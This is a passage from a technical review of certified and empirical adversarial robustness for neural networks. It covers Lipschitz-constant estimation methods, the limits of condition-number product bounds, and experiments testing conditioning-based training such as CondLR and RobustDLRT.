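Jordan and Dimakis chose a slow method, LipMIP, which uses mixed-integer programming. Mixed-integer programming optimises a function subject to linear constraints and requires some variables to be whole numbers. In LipMIP, each ReLU gets a variable that is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive. Constraints link this variable to the sign of the ReLU's argument, so the solver can only choose combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that occur somewhere in the region. Further constraints reproduce backpropagation, and the solver maximises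 the norm of the resulting gradient.

The gradient of the example network's margin is (2a − b, −2a − b), where a and b are the variables for the two ReLUs. If x1 and x2 can each move by up to 0.3 from (1.4, 0.5), then x1 − x2 is always positive, so a must be 1. The sum x1 + x2 can be on either side of 2, so b can be 0 or 1. The candidate gradients are therefore (2, −2) and (1, −3). Both have ℓ1 norm 4, so the local constant for ℓ∞ perturbations is 4.

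The computed constant is exact if the network is in general position. Otherwise, the solver may use an impossible combination of slopes at a kink, as automatic differentiation can, and return a constant that is too large.

Sbihi, Jan and Couellan (2024), in *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem*, avoid this by requiring every ReLU's argument to be at least a small distance from zero. If that distance is too large, the solver misses narrow regions. For example, the function ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) has slope 1 between −1 and 1 and slope 0 elsewhere. If both arguments must be more than 1 away from zero, no point between −1 and 1 qualifies, and the computed constant drops to 0. Sbihi and colleagues also extend the approach to the Euclidean norm, which LipMIP does not handle in its basic form, but they report no numerical tests.

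LipMIP took 69 seconds on average for each ball in the MNIST experiment, with wide variation, and it does not scale much further. Shi and colleagues ran it on a small fully connected network with 16 inputs and 32 units per hidden layer, and it found the exact constant, 12.13, in 16 seconds. With 64 units per layer, it did not finish in 1,000 seconds. It still returns a valid upper bound when stopped early, but here that bound was 103, about three times the 33 that multiplying the layers' norms gives instantly. LipBaB, an exact method by Bhowmick and colleagues that splits the input region along the network's kinks, was faster on the smaller network but could not finish the larger one within its limit of about a minute.

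### Upper bounds by bound propagation

An upper bound on L is enough for a valid certificate and takes much less computation than L itself. Shi and colleagues obtain one with bound propagation, which replaces each nonlinear step with simple upper and lower bounds and carries them through the network. They first bound the argument of every ReLU over the ball. If the argument cannot change sign, the ReLU's derivative is fixed at 0 or 1. Otherwise, the derivative may be anything from 0 to 1. They then work through backpropagation, using two linear functions to bound each product of an uncertain derivative and the derivative from the layer above.

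Linear functions give a tighter bound in the example network. In the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3 around (1.4, 0.5), the margin's gradient is (2 − b, −2 − b), with b between 0 and 1. Bounding the entries separately gives absolute values of at most 2 and 3, so the ℓ1 norm is at most 5. But the entries can't reach these maxima together, because the first requires b = 0 and the second requires b = 1. Linear functions keep the dependence on b, which cancels in the sum (2 − b) + (2 + b) and leaves exactly 4. When linear bounds are still too loose, the method can split an uncertain ReLU into an active and an inactive case and bound each separately.

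Shi and colleagues applied the method to convolutional networks with up to six layers, on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The method took 137 seconds per image on the largest TinyImageNet network. The average bound on that network's ℓ∞ constant was about 25,000, compared with 714,000 for the earlier method RecurJac and 87 million for the product of the layer norms.

Such improvements can still leave the certificate too small to be useful. For a four-layer CIFAR-10 network, the average bound was about 18,600. This allows each logit to change by up to 18,600 times the change per pixel, and the margin by twice that. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a margin of 10 would guarantee the prediction only for changes below 0.0003 per pixel, less than a tenth of one 8-bit step. The network may really be that steep somewhere in the ball, or the bound may be loose, and no exact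 value is available to check which.

### Upper bounds by semidefinite programming

Semidefinite methods bound the Euclidean constant by comparing pairs of inputs, so they do not need a Jacobian. For any two inputs, let u be the difference between the arguments of a ReLU and v the difference between its outputs. Since v always lies between 0 and u, the product v(v − u) is never positive. LipSDP (Fazlyab et al., 2019) multiplies this inequality for each ReLU by a nonnegative number and adds the results. It searches for the multipliers that give the smallest L for which the sum implies that the output change is at most L times the input change. This search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. For deep networks, this matrix becomes too large to handle.

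*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) breaks the problem into a sequence of small ones, one per layer. A matrix carries the information needed from each layer to the next, so the running time grows only linearly with depth. At each layer, the method also uses the size of the ball to bound how far every unit's argument can move from its value at the centre. If the argument cannot reach zero, the ReLU cannot switch, and the inequality for v becomes an equation, either v = u or v = 0. At (1.4, 0.5), for instance, the second ReLU's argument is −0.1. In a ball of radius 0.05, it stays below −0.029 and the ReLU remains inactive. In a ball of radius 0.1, it can rise to 0.041, so the method has to allow for both states.

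Xu and Sivaranjani tested the method on random networks with up to 70 layers and 120 units per layer, but only five inputs and two outputs. For one network with 40 layers, the most accurate variant gave a bound more than ten million times lower than the bound from a version of LipSDP that analyses ten layers at a time. The comparison favours the new method because its bound only has to hold within a ball of radius 1, while LipSDP's has to hold for all inputs.

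Another of their experiments shows how small a ball may have to be for the gradient at its centre to describe it well. A random 30-layer network with leaky ReLUs had a gradient norm of 0.0015 at the centre of the ball, while the product of its layer norms was about 3 × 10¹⁰. The most accurate variant's bound fell sharply once the radius reached 1/25 (1.6% of the input's length), and approached the gradient norm at the centre as the ball shrank further. A bound close to that norm proves that no part of the ball is much steeper than the centre. In larger balls, the high bounds could come from steep regions or from looseness in the method.

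For an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 128 units, the method's certificates were on average 6.14 times as large as those based on the product of the layer norms. The current version handles only fully connected networks, and Xu and Sivaranjani leave convolutional and residual networks to future work.

### Estimates by sampling

Sampling is the only approach discussed here that its developers applied to full-size ImageNet classifiers. CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, computes the gradient norm of the margin at random points in the ball, in 500 batches of 1,024 points, and records the largest norm in each batch. The largest recorded norm may still be below the true maximum, so CLEVER extrapolates. According to a theorem from extreme value theory, if the suitably rescaled maxima of ever larger samples converge to a distribution, that distribution belongs to one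 of three families. CLEVER fits the family with a finite upper end, the reverse Weibull distribution, to the batch maxima and uses that upper end as its estimate of L. The score is the margin divided by this estimate, or the radius of the ball if that is smaller.

Backpropagation is the only computationally demanding step, so Weng and colleagues could apply CLEVER to ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and MobileNet, which have 150,528 inputs in their setup. They found that the fitted distribution matched the sampled maxima well for nearly all images. This is limited support, because a good fit gives little information about steep regions that the samples never reached. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to a ReLU network, whose gradient norm takes only finitely many values. With large enough batches, every batch would have the same maximum, so there would be no distribution to fit.

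Random sampling is very likely to miss a steep region in high dimensions. A random point in a Euclidean ball of radius R usually lies close to the surface, but its displacement in any one direction is typically only R/√d, where d is the number of inputs. With the radius of 5 that Weng and colleagues used and 150,528 inputs, this is about 0.013. A kink 0.1 away is almost eight standard deviations out, so all 512,000 samples would almost certainly miss it, although an attacker could easily reach it by moving straight towards it.

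CLEVER's score is therefore an estimate of a lower bound, and it can exceed the true minimal perturbation. In one test, an attack succeeded with a perturbation smaller than the score for up to 25% of the Inception-v3 images. CLEVER also fails on functions with steps, such as Goodfellow's staircase.

LipMIP's exact values can be used to measure the errors of the faster methods, at least on tiny networks. Jordan and Dimakis did this for the MNIST network described above and for a network with ten inputs trained on synthetic data. FastLip is the predecessor of RecurJac, and LipLP is LipMIP without the requirement that variables be whole numbers.

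| Method | Type of result | Average error, MNIST | Average error, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| random sampling | lower bound | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | estimate | −37% | +28% |
| LipMIP | exact | 0% | 0% |
| LipLP | upper bound | +39% | +362% |
| FastLip | upper bound | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP | upper bound | +114% | +39% |
| product of layer norms | upper bound | +213% | +997% |

Underestimating L by 37% makes the resulting distance 59% too large, which overstates how large a perturbation is safe, while overestimating L by 39% makes the distance 28% too small, which is overly cautious but safe. On the MNIST network, CLEVER's extrapolation closed only a small part of the gap left by plain sampling, and on the synthetic data it overshot. The order of the upper bounds also changed between the two networks, so neither column is a reliable guide to other networks. LipSDP was at a disadvantage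 in both because it bounds the Euclidean constant and the comparison used a different norm.

### Smooth networks without a global bound

Kinks limit how far a Jacobian remains valid, but smoothness alone does not limit a network's sensitivity. The best-known example is dot-product attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens, the vectors that represent pieces of text. Every ReLU network has a global Lipschitz constant, but Luo and colleagues cite a proof that dot-product attention does not, even though it is differentiable any number of times at every input.

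An example with three tokens shows why no single constant can bound the slope for all inputs. Let each token be a single number and set all the learned weights to 1. The output for a token t is then a weighted average of all the tokens, with each token u weighted in proportion to e^(t·u). If the tokens are 0, s and −s, all three weights for the first token are equal and its output is 0. A small increase in the first token raises the weight of s and lowers the weight of −s. The slope of the first output with respect to the first token is (1 + 2s²)/3, which grows without limit as s increases. It is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100.

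Even without kinks, the gradient also poorly approximates the effect of moderate perturbations here. For s = 10, extrapolating from the slope gives an increase of 33.5 in the first token's output when the token is raised from 0 to 0.5. The output actually rises to 9.9, because it is an average and cannot exceed 10. In a smooth network, curvature limits the range over which the linear approximation is accurate, much as kinks do in a ReLU network.

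Attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded set of inputs, so a certificate based on a ball is still possible. Luo and colleagues list several upper bounds, including one by Castin and colleagues that grows with the square of the ball's radius and the square root of the number of tokens. For the three tokens with s = 10, this bound is about 1,250 over all inputs whose token vectors are no longer than these, compared with the slope of 67 at this input. Transformers usually normalise tokens before attention, which limits the vectors' length and keeps the constant finite. The upper bound still grows with the number of tokens, so a certificate for a short text does not automatically apply to a long one.

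## Does the conditioning of the layers tell us the conditioning of the network?

Multiplying the norms of a network's layers gives an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant with almost no computation. The relative condition numbers of successive layers can also be multiplied to bound the condition number of the whole network, but replacing a layer's condition number with that of its weight matrix requires conditions that most networks don't meet. When those conditions hold, the singular values of the weight matrices bound the network's condition number, and a training method could lower it by adjusting them. Savostianova and colleagues proposed such a bound and built a training method, CondLR, on it.

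### The composition inequality

Suppose that a function ψ maps the input x to an intermediate vector ψ(x), and φ maps that vector to the output. If none of the three vectors is zero and both condition numbers are finite, then

cond(φ∘ψ, x) ≤ cond(φ, ψ(x)) · cond(ψ, x)

To prove this, perturb x by a small vector d. If ψ(x) stays the same, so does the output, and the amplification factor is zero. Otherwise, the factor is the product of two ratios:

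(relative change in output / relative change in ψ(x)) · (relative change in ψ(x) / relative change in x)

As d shrinks, the change in ψ(x) shrinks too, because ψ has a finite condition number. So in the limit, the first ratio is at most cond(φ, ψ(x)) and the second is at most cond(ψ, x). The proof uses no derivatives, so the inequality also holds at kinks.

In the example network at (2, 1), the first affine layer outputs (1, 1) and has a condition number of √2·√5/√2 ≈ 2.24. Both ReLUs are active, so their layer has a condition number of 1. The last layer doubles the first entry and has a condition number of 2·√2/√5 ≈ 1.26. The product, about 2.83, equals the condition number of the network.

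More often, the product of the layers' condition numbers is too large, because successive layers amplify different perturbations. If one layer multiplies the first entry by 10 and the next multiplies the second entry by 10, together they multiply the whole vector by 10, so the network's condition number is 1. At the input (1, 1), the product is 10.

These products apply to a single input. To cover all inputs, Savostianova and colleagues take the largest condition number of each layer. A linear layer x ↦ Wx has the condition number ‖W‖·‖x‖/‖Wx‖. If W sends no nonzero vector to zero, this is at most the matrix condition number of W, its largest singular value divided by its smallest. Multiplying over all layers gives the product bound:

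cond(f) ≤ (product of the activation functions' largest condition numbers) · (product of the matrix condition numbers)

where cond(f) is the supremum of the network's condition number over all nonzero inputs.

### Why the product bound can fail

The first factor is infinite for ReLU, which explains why Savostianova and colleagues leave ReLU off their list of suitable activation functions. At the input (ε, −1), with ε small and positive, ReLU outputs (ε, 0) and has a condition number of about 1/ε, which grows without bound as ε approaches 0.

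Leaky ReLU is listed with a condition number of 1. This is its componentwise value, since a small percentage change in any nonzero entry of the input changes the same entry of the output by the same percentage. But the bound measures whole vectors by their Euclidean length. If the slope for negative numbers is α < 1, leaky ReLU maps (ε, −1) to (ε, −α), and its condition number at that input approaches 1/α as ε approaches zero. The LeNet5 network in COMPiLELab's *CondLR*, the code published with the method, has three leaky ReLU layers with PyTorch's default slope of 0.01. Each can contribute a factor of 100, so the three can loosen the bound by a factor of a million.

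Other functions on the list have a similar problem. In one dimension, the condition number of tanh never exceeds 1, but at (0, 5) its normwise condition number is about 5, and it keeps growing as the second entry increases. The constants given for softplus and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU, cover only nonnegative inputs. At −5, softplus has a condition number of about 5 even in one dimension. Limiting the size of the inputs keeps these condition numbers bounded, but the bounds can be much larger than the published constants.

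Using componentwise condition numbers throughout would not fix the bound, because cancellation can make them large even for an orthogonal matrix. For example, the orthogonal matrix [[1, −1], [1, 1]]/√2 has a matrix condition number of 1, but its componentwise condition number at (1.01, 1) is 201.

The problem is more serious when a layer reduces the number of dimensions. Savostianova and colleagues define the matrix condition number as ‖W‖·‖W⁺‖, where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse. This uses the smallest nonzero singular value, so it ignores the directions that W sends to zero. For example, W = (1, 0) keeps the first entry of a vector and discards the second. Its only singular value is 1, so the matrix condition number is 1. But at x = (ε, 1) the layer outputs ε, and its relative condition number is √(1 + ε²)/ε ≈ 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, changing the input by 1% of its length can double the output.

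This counterexample applies to the low-rank networks for which CondLR was designed. Halving the number of parameters in a layer with a 1000 × 1000 weight matrix limits the rank to 224, so the layer maps a 776-dimensional subspace of inputs to zero. The layer's relative condition number is unbounded near that subspace, whatever the nonzero singular values are. The bound would hold if zero were counted as the smallest singular value, but it would then be infinite.

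Biases also make the bound invalid. Suppose the example network used leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.1 instead of ReLU. Its weight matrices have condition numbers 1 and 2, and the activation contributes a factor of at most 10, so the bound is 20. At (1.01, 1), both arguments of the activation are positive, so the change of activation has no effect, and the actual condition number is about 180. It is this large because the bias of −2 cancels almost all of x1 + x2, and the condition number of the weight matrix does not account for the bias.

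*Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake, 2025) states the same product bound and suggests folding the biases into the weights by appending a constant 1 to the layer's input and the bias to its weight matrix as an extra column. The first matrix of the example network then has three columns but only two rows, so it reduces the number of dimensions and the previous problem returns. Adding a third row that passes the constant on makes the matrix invertible. The bound then holds, but for the relative change in (f(x), 1), whose length is never below 1. At (1.01, 1), the condition number of this extended output is about 4.9, which does not reveal the 180 for the output itself.

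Singh, Sinha and Krishnamurthy (2018), in *Neural Networks in Adversarial Setting and Ill-Conditioned Weight Space*, measure a layer's change relative to Wx, the output before adding the bias. But the next layer receives Wx + b, which may be much shorter. At x = (1.01, 1), Wx is (0.01, 2.01) and Wx + b is (0.01, 0.01), so Wx is 142 times as long as Wx + b.

For convolutional layers, all three groups arrange the filters into a matrix and control its singular values, which can differ from those of the convolution. For example, a filter that adds two neighbouring values and divides the sum by √2 becomes a single-row matrix with singular value 1. But the convolution multiplies a constant signal by √2 and turns the alternating signal 1, −1, 1, −1 into zeros.

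These objections don't affect the composition inequality, which uses each layer's condition number at the vector that layer receives. Well-conditioned weight matrices may still make networks more robust in practice, but the bound can't guarantee it, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

### Conditioning as a training target

Singh and colleagues added a penalty that pushes each layer's weight matrix towards orthogonality. They chose its strength from the layers' condition numbers and the ordinary validation accuracy, without looking at results under attack. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, the penalty lowered the largest matrix condition number from 17.6 to 3.7. They attacked the network with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by a fixed amount in whichever direction increases the training loss. With changes of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the penalty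 raised accuracy under attack from 79.1% to 87.6%. With changes of 0.3, accuracy was below 3% with or without the penalty.

Adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data, had a far larger effect. It raised accuracy under the 0.3 attack from 2.4% to 87.3%, while the largest condition number rose from 17.6 to 121.8. A network can therefore become more robust to an attack while its weight matrices become worse conditioned.

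Combining adversarial training with the penalty gave 97.9% accuracy under the 0.3 attack, but 96.6% under the 0.1 attack. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the size of the attack, because a larger limit still allows every smaller perturbation. The single-step attack must have missed perturbations that cause misclassification, so the 97.9% overstates the network's robustness.

CondLR compresses each weight matrix while controlling its conditioning. It writes the matrix as USVᵀ, where U and V each have r orthonormal columns and S is a small r × r matrix with the same nonzero singular values as the full product. After each training step, CondLR moves any singular values of S that fall outside a band around their root mean square to the nearest edge of that band. A tolerance τ sets the width of the band so that the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest is at most 1 + τ.

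Ordinary low-rank training can make the ratio much larger, which motivated the work. When Savostianova and colleagues trained LeNet5 on MNIST, the layers' condition numbers rose only moderately in the full network, but by orders of magnitude when existing methods removed 80% of the parameters.

The main comparison used VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The single-step attack changed each pixel by 0.006, or about 1.5 intensity levels in an 8-bit image. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, took ten gradient steps and stayed within a Euclidean distance of 0.3 of the original image. Projected SGD is an existing training method that keeps full-size weight matrices orthogonal.

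| Training method | Parameters removed | Largest ratio allowed | No attack | Single step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 0% | no limit | 91.0% | 45.9% | 31.9% |
| Projected SGD | 0% | 1 | 89.7% | 45.7% | 23.6% |
| CondLR, all singular values 1 | 50% | 1 | 91.4% | 40.5% | 13.9% |
| CondLR, τ = 0 | 50% | 1 | 91.0% | 42.9% | 20.8% |
| CondLR, τ = 0.1 | 50% | 1.1 | 90.9% | 48.8% | 54.6% |
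| CondLR, τ = 0.5 | 50% | 1.5 | 90.0% | 50.2% | 54.3% |
| ordinary low-rank factors | 50% | no limit | 90.0% | 38.5% | 21.8% |
| SVD pruning | 50% | no limit | 89.9% | 37.0% | 19.9% |

Under the single-step attack, every version of CondLR beat the low-rank methods without conditioning, and two also beat the standard network. With 80% of the parameters removed, CondLR with a tolerance still beat the other low-rank methods (36.7% to 40.1%, against 29.3% to 30.9%) but did worse than the standard network.

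The ratio did not determine robustness in these experiments. The networks with a ratio of exactly 1 should have been the most robust if it did, but all of them did worse than the standard network, slightly under the single-step attack and by at least eight percentage points under the ten-step attack. The networks that allowed ratios of 1.1 and 1.5 did much better, although the bound is weaker for them.

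Their results under the ten-step attack are also suspicious. When the attack grew from 0.2 to 0.3, the standard network's accuracy fell from 42.2% to 31.9%, but that of CondLR with τ = 0.1 fell only from 56.9% to 54.6%. This could be gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are uninformative but the model isn't robust. For example, if a network is so confident that the gradient of its loss rounds to zero, a gradient attack has no direction to follow. CondLR's accuracy also varied far more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 7.9 percentage points against 1.4 for the standard network. An attack that doesn't use gradients could show whether the robustness is real, but Savostianova and colleagues did not report one.

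On a WideResNet, a network with connections that skip layers, CondLR brought no clear gain. Under the largest single-step attack on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 72.2% to 72.4% at 50% compression, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. The ten-step attack lowered accuracy less than the single-step one, so it was not a demanding test.

### Tests with more attacks

Schotthöfer and colleagues replaced CondLR's hard limits with a penalty and called their method RobustDLRT. For the small matrix S, the penalty is

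R(S) = ‖SᵀS − α²I‖

where I is the identity matrix, α² is the average squared singular value and the norm is the Frobenius norm. R is zero when all singular values are equal. They prove that the matrix condition number is at most exp(R/(√2·s²)), where s is the smallest singular value. For singular values 2 and 1, R is about 2.12 and the bound is 4.5, compared with a true ratio of 2. Unlike CondLR, the method also chooses each layer's rank during training.

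They tested two VGG networks and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and on UCM, a set of 2,100 aerial photographs in 21 classes of land use. They used a single-step attack and two five-step attacks, Jitter and Mixup. Jitter adds random noise to the network's output probabilities before calculating the gradient, and Mixup uses gradients from several dimmed copies of the image. All three attacks limit the change in each input entry. For each kind of attack, the table gives accuracy at the largest attack size they report for all the networks, in the order standard / low-rank / RobustDLRT.

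| Network and data | Single step, 0.3 | Jitter, 0.045 | Mixup, 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, UCM | 55.0 / 43.4 / 53.3% | 85.1 / 67.4 / 79.8% | 23.1 / 20.1 / 47.3% |
| VGG11, UCM | 39.5 / 28.9 / 32.9% | 85.2 / 63.4 / 74.3% | 22.0 / 14.2 / 28.6% |
| transformer, UCM | 89.7 / 62.5 / 69.9% | 93.2 / 79.8 / 84.2% | 43.9 / 35.9 / 40.8% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 35.0 / 28.7 / 32.8% | 73.5 / 66.2 / 69.9% | 16.1 / 39.0 / 81.3% |
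| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 31.8 / 21.6 / 30.8% | 68.6 / 58.6 / 65.6% | 9.0 / 22.9 / 65.9% |
| transformer, CIFAR-10 | 32.1 / 30.3 / 38.1% | 77.2 / 76.2 / 83.0% | 13.3 / 14.5 / 18.3% |

The penalty improved on ordinary low-rank training in all 18 comparisons, with about 94% to 96% of the parameters removed from the VGG networks and 75% to 88% from the transformers. RobustDLRT did better than the standard network in five of six comparisons under Mixup, but in only one of six under the single-step attack and one of six under Jitter.

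The Mixup figures are hard to believe as measures of robustness. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, RobustDLRT has 81.3% accuracy under Mixup with a limit of 0.75, but only 32.8% under the single-step attack with a limit of 0.3. Mixup's larger limit also allows every perturbation that succeeded in the single-step attack, so the true robust accuracy at 0.75 must be far below 81.3%.

Schotthöfer and colleagues also selected the best penalty strength separately for each attack. For VGG16 on UCM they used 0.075, 0.2 and 0.15, so the three RobustDLRT figures in that row come from three different networks. A defender has to choose one of them without knowing the attack.

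In a comparison modelled on the CondLR experiment, RobustDLRT reached 54.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the single-step attack of size 0.006, while the best CondLR result was 50.2%. But the standard network of Schotthöfer and colleagues already reached 53.7%, almost eight percentage points more than the standard network in the CondLR experiment. Their networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which may explain some of this difference. RobustDLRT gained only 0.4 points over its own standard network, at a much higher compression.

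The penalty can also help without compression. On the full-size VGG16 for UCM, a strength of 0.1 raised accuracy under the 0.3 single-step attack from 55.0% to 68.0% without lowering accuracy on clean images. But a strength of 0.01 lowered accuracy under the same attack to 48.9%, so robustness doesn't improve steadily as the penalty gets stronger.

### The ratio or the largest singular value?

Halving a matrix's smallest singular value doubles its condition number, and so does doubling its largest. Only the second change affects a Lipschitz bound, which depends only on the largest singular value. Training that equalizes the singular values may therefore help because it lowers the largest one, not because it improves the condition number.

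The measurements of Schotthöfer and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. In one layer of VGG16, the singular values ranged from 0.94 to 1.86 after standard training and from 0.82 to 2.78 after low-rank training. The largest rose by 49%, while the smallest fell by only 13%. Their penalty also acts mainly on large singular values, because its gradient with respect to a singular value s is proportional to s(s² − α²). With α = 1, the penalty lowers a singular value of 2 about 60 times as strongly as it raises one of 0.1.

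The largest singular value cannot be the whole explanation either. Multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network without biases by 10 makes every layer's largest singular value ten times as large, but it scales all the logits by the same factor and leaves the adversarial examples unchanged. A useful measure therefore has to compare the largest singular value with something else.

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) compares a matrix's largest singular value with its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. If a matrix has a Frobenius norm of 10 and 100 equal singular values, each is 1. If it has the same norm but only four nonzero singular values, all equal, each is 5. The ratio of largest to smallest nonzero singular value is 1 in both cases, but the second matrix can amplify a perturbation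 five times as much. This would explain why compression can make a network vulnerable even when its matrices have perfect condition numbers.

To test this idea, Barsbey and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 units on MNIST. They penalized the sum of the singular values to concentrate them in a few directions, and rescaled the weights after every step to keep the Frobenius norm fixed. As the singular values became more concentrated, accuracy under attack fell sharply. The perturbations also aligned more closely with the leading singular directions and caused larger relative changes in the hidden layer. Larger networks on CIFAR-10 also lost robustness, and this effect persisted under adversarial training.

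Barsbey and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the robustness gap, the increase in a network's loss under attack. Across versions of a small network with different ranks, the bound had a correlation of 0.947 with the measured gap. The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because any quantity that changes steadily with rank would correlate well with the gap. Concentrating the singular values usually increases their ratio, so these experiments do not rule out an effect of the ratio.

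In another experiment, Barsbey and colleagues trained networks with larger fixed Frobenius norms and without a penalty that concentrates the weights. These networks were also less robust to ordinary attacks. Since scaling up a finished network would not have this effect, the larger norm must have changed what the networks learned. Concentrating the weights in a few rows made networks more vulnerable to universal adversarial perturbations, which fool a network on many images, but increasing the norm did not.

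Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, argue that both quantities matter, at different levels of sparsity. They study pruning, which sets individual weights to zero. In their account, moderate pruning improves robustness by lowering the Lipschitz constant, but heavy pruning makes the weight matrices so badly conditioned that robustness falls again. Their main theoretical result is

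L / (2‖W‖) ≤ matrix condition number of W

where L is the local Lipschitz constant of the margin. But for a single linear layer, L is at most √2·‖W‖, so the left side never exceeds 0.71, while a condition number is never below 1. The inequality then holds for any W and gives no reason to expect the condition number to take over at high sparsity.

Their experiments are stronger evidence that the size of the weight matrices matters than that the ratio of their singular values does. Their "condition number constraint" is a penalty equal to the sum over all layers of log(0.0001 + ‖W‖²), where ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm of the layer's weight matrix. Dividing a weight matrix by 10 lowers this penalty but leaves the ratio of its singular values unchanged.

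Feng and colleagues tested the constraint on an adversarially trained WideResNet for CIFAR-10. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.6% to 53.5% with 95% of the weights removed, and from 49.9% to 54.1% with 90% removed. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, so gradient masking is a less likely explanation here than in the CondLR experiment. They also report lower condition numbers, although the penalty does not target condition numbers directly.

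The orthogonal networks in the CondLR experiment are hard to reconcile with either explanation. Projected SGD makes every singular value of the arranged filters equal to 1. This minimizes the ratio of the largest to the smallest and, among full-rank matrices with the same Frobenius norm, also minimizes the largest. Yet these networks were no more robust than the standard one. One possible reason is that the singular values of the arranged filters are not those of the convolutions. Another is that the margins, which neither explanation includes, may have shrunk along with the Lipschitz constant.

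An experiment that none of these studies ran could separate the two explanations. It would raise only the smallest singular values of each layer while holding the largest one and the Frobenius norm fixed. If the ratio itself matters, robust accuracy under AutoAttack should improve.

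## Do these measures predict measured adversarial vulnerability?

A measure of sensitivity helps a defender only if high values correlate with successful attacks. Researchers have tested this by comparing inputs within one network, different networks, or the same network before and after a change in training. The first comparison shows whether the measure picks out the images that are easiest to attack. A measure can do this badly and still predict which networks are more vulnerable, because averaging over thousands of images hides most of the differences between individual images.

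### The condition number of the margin

Theory makes a clear prediction about one quantity, the relative condition number of the margin. The margin g is a single number, so its Jacobian is its gradient ∇g and its condition number is ‖∇g‖·‖x‖/|g|. The gradient estimate of the distance to the decision boundary is |g|/‖∇g‖. Dividing this by ‖x‖ gives a relative distance:

relative distance to the boundary ≈ |g| / (‖∇g‖·‖x‖) = 1 / cond(g, x)

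The class changes when the margin falls to zero, so if a 1% change in the input can lower the margin by 7%, a change of about 14% is enough.

In the example network at (2, 1), the margin is 1, its gradient has length √10 and the input has length √5, so the condition number is √50 ≈ 7.07. Its reciprocal, 0.141, matches the 14% backward error found earlier for the nearest tie, at (1.9, 1.3). The componentwise condition number is (1·2 + 3·1)/1 = 5. Its reciprocal is 20%, and lowering x1 by 20% while raising x2 by 20% gives (1.6, 1.2), where both logits equal 0.8. With more than two classes, the estimate uses the rival class whose margin has the largest condition number.

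The condition number of the whole output has no such link to the decision boundary. At the input (2, 1) it is 2.83, and its reciprocal is 0.354. A perturbation of that relative size could change the output by up to 100% of its length, but a smaller change can produce a tie. At the input (1.9, 1.3) the output is (1.2, 1.2), a change of 37% from the output at (2, 1). The class already changes at a relative perturbation of 0.141, so 0.354 is not a safe radius.

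The mismatch can be far larger. Suppose the last layer's biases add 100 to both logits. Every margin, softmax probability and decision stays the same, but the output at (2, 1) is now (102, 101), about 64 times as long as before, and the network's condition number there falls from 2.83 to 0.044. Judging by the reciprocal, perturbations up to 23 times as long as the input would be harmless. The usual training loss depends only on differences between logits, so it is the same whatever the size of this common shift.

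What the output's condition number leaves out is the size of the margin relative to the output. The margin is a difference of two logits, so its gradient is at most √2·‖J‖, and therefore

cond(g, x) ≤ √2 · cond(f, x) · ‖f(x)‖ / |g(x)|

Two inputs can have the same cond(f, x) and very different values of ‖f(x)‖/|g(x)|. With two classes, we can fix this by subtracting the average logit from each logit, which makes the output's condition number equal to the margin's, 7.07. With ten classes, subtracting the average removes only the shift common to all the logits. A very negative logit for an implausible class still lengthens the output vector and lowers the condition number, even though that class is not involved in the nearest decision boundary.

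*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists large Jacobians and closeness to the decision boundary as separate explanations that earlier researchers gave for vulnerability. The margin's condition number combines the two.

### Which inputs are easiest to attack?

Beerens and Higham ran the most direct test of the relative condition number, using the version for the whole output. Their network had one hidden layer of 100 tanh units and classified 97% of MNIST test images correctly. They took 1,000 correctly classified images, computed μ2 for each, and searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the class. They targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, recomputed the Jacobian over about 30 small steps, and kept the smallest successful perturbation.

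The correlation between μ2 and the relative size of that perturbation was −0.52, which has the expected sign because a larger condition number should mean a smaller perturbation. A straight line fitted to μ2 would account for 27% of the variance in perturbation size. For the componentwise measure μ∞, the correlation was −0.33 with an attack that minimises the largest relative change in any pixel, and −0.34 with one that leaves blank pixels unchanged but minimises the Euclidean length. μ∞ therefore accounts for only 11% or 12% of the variance.

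Some of this weakness comes from using an ordinary correlation coefficient, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, when theory predicts a reciprocal relationship. Suppose five inputs had condition numbers of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and the distances were exactly 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. The correlation would be −0.75, even though the distances match the prediction exactly. A rank correlation, which compares only the order, would be −1.

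Beerens and Higham suggest that μ∞ did worse than μ2 because the componentwise perturbations are larger, which makes the linear approximation less accurate. This is plausible because the network's curvature mattered even for the normwise attack, which needed clearly larger perturbations when it used the Jacobian only once than when it kept recomputing it. Another possible cause is that a pixel already at full intensity can only get darker, while μ∞ allows it to change in both directions.

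But linearisation error cannot be the whole explanation, because the output's condition number can rank inputs wrongly even when the linear approximation is exact. The example network shows this at two inputs in the same linear region:

| Input | Output | Condition number of output | Condition number of margin | Relative distance to tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 2.83 | 7.07 | 0.141 |
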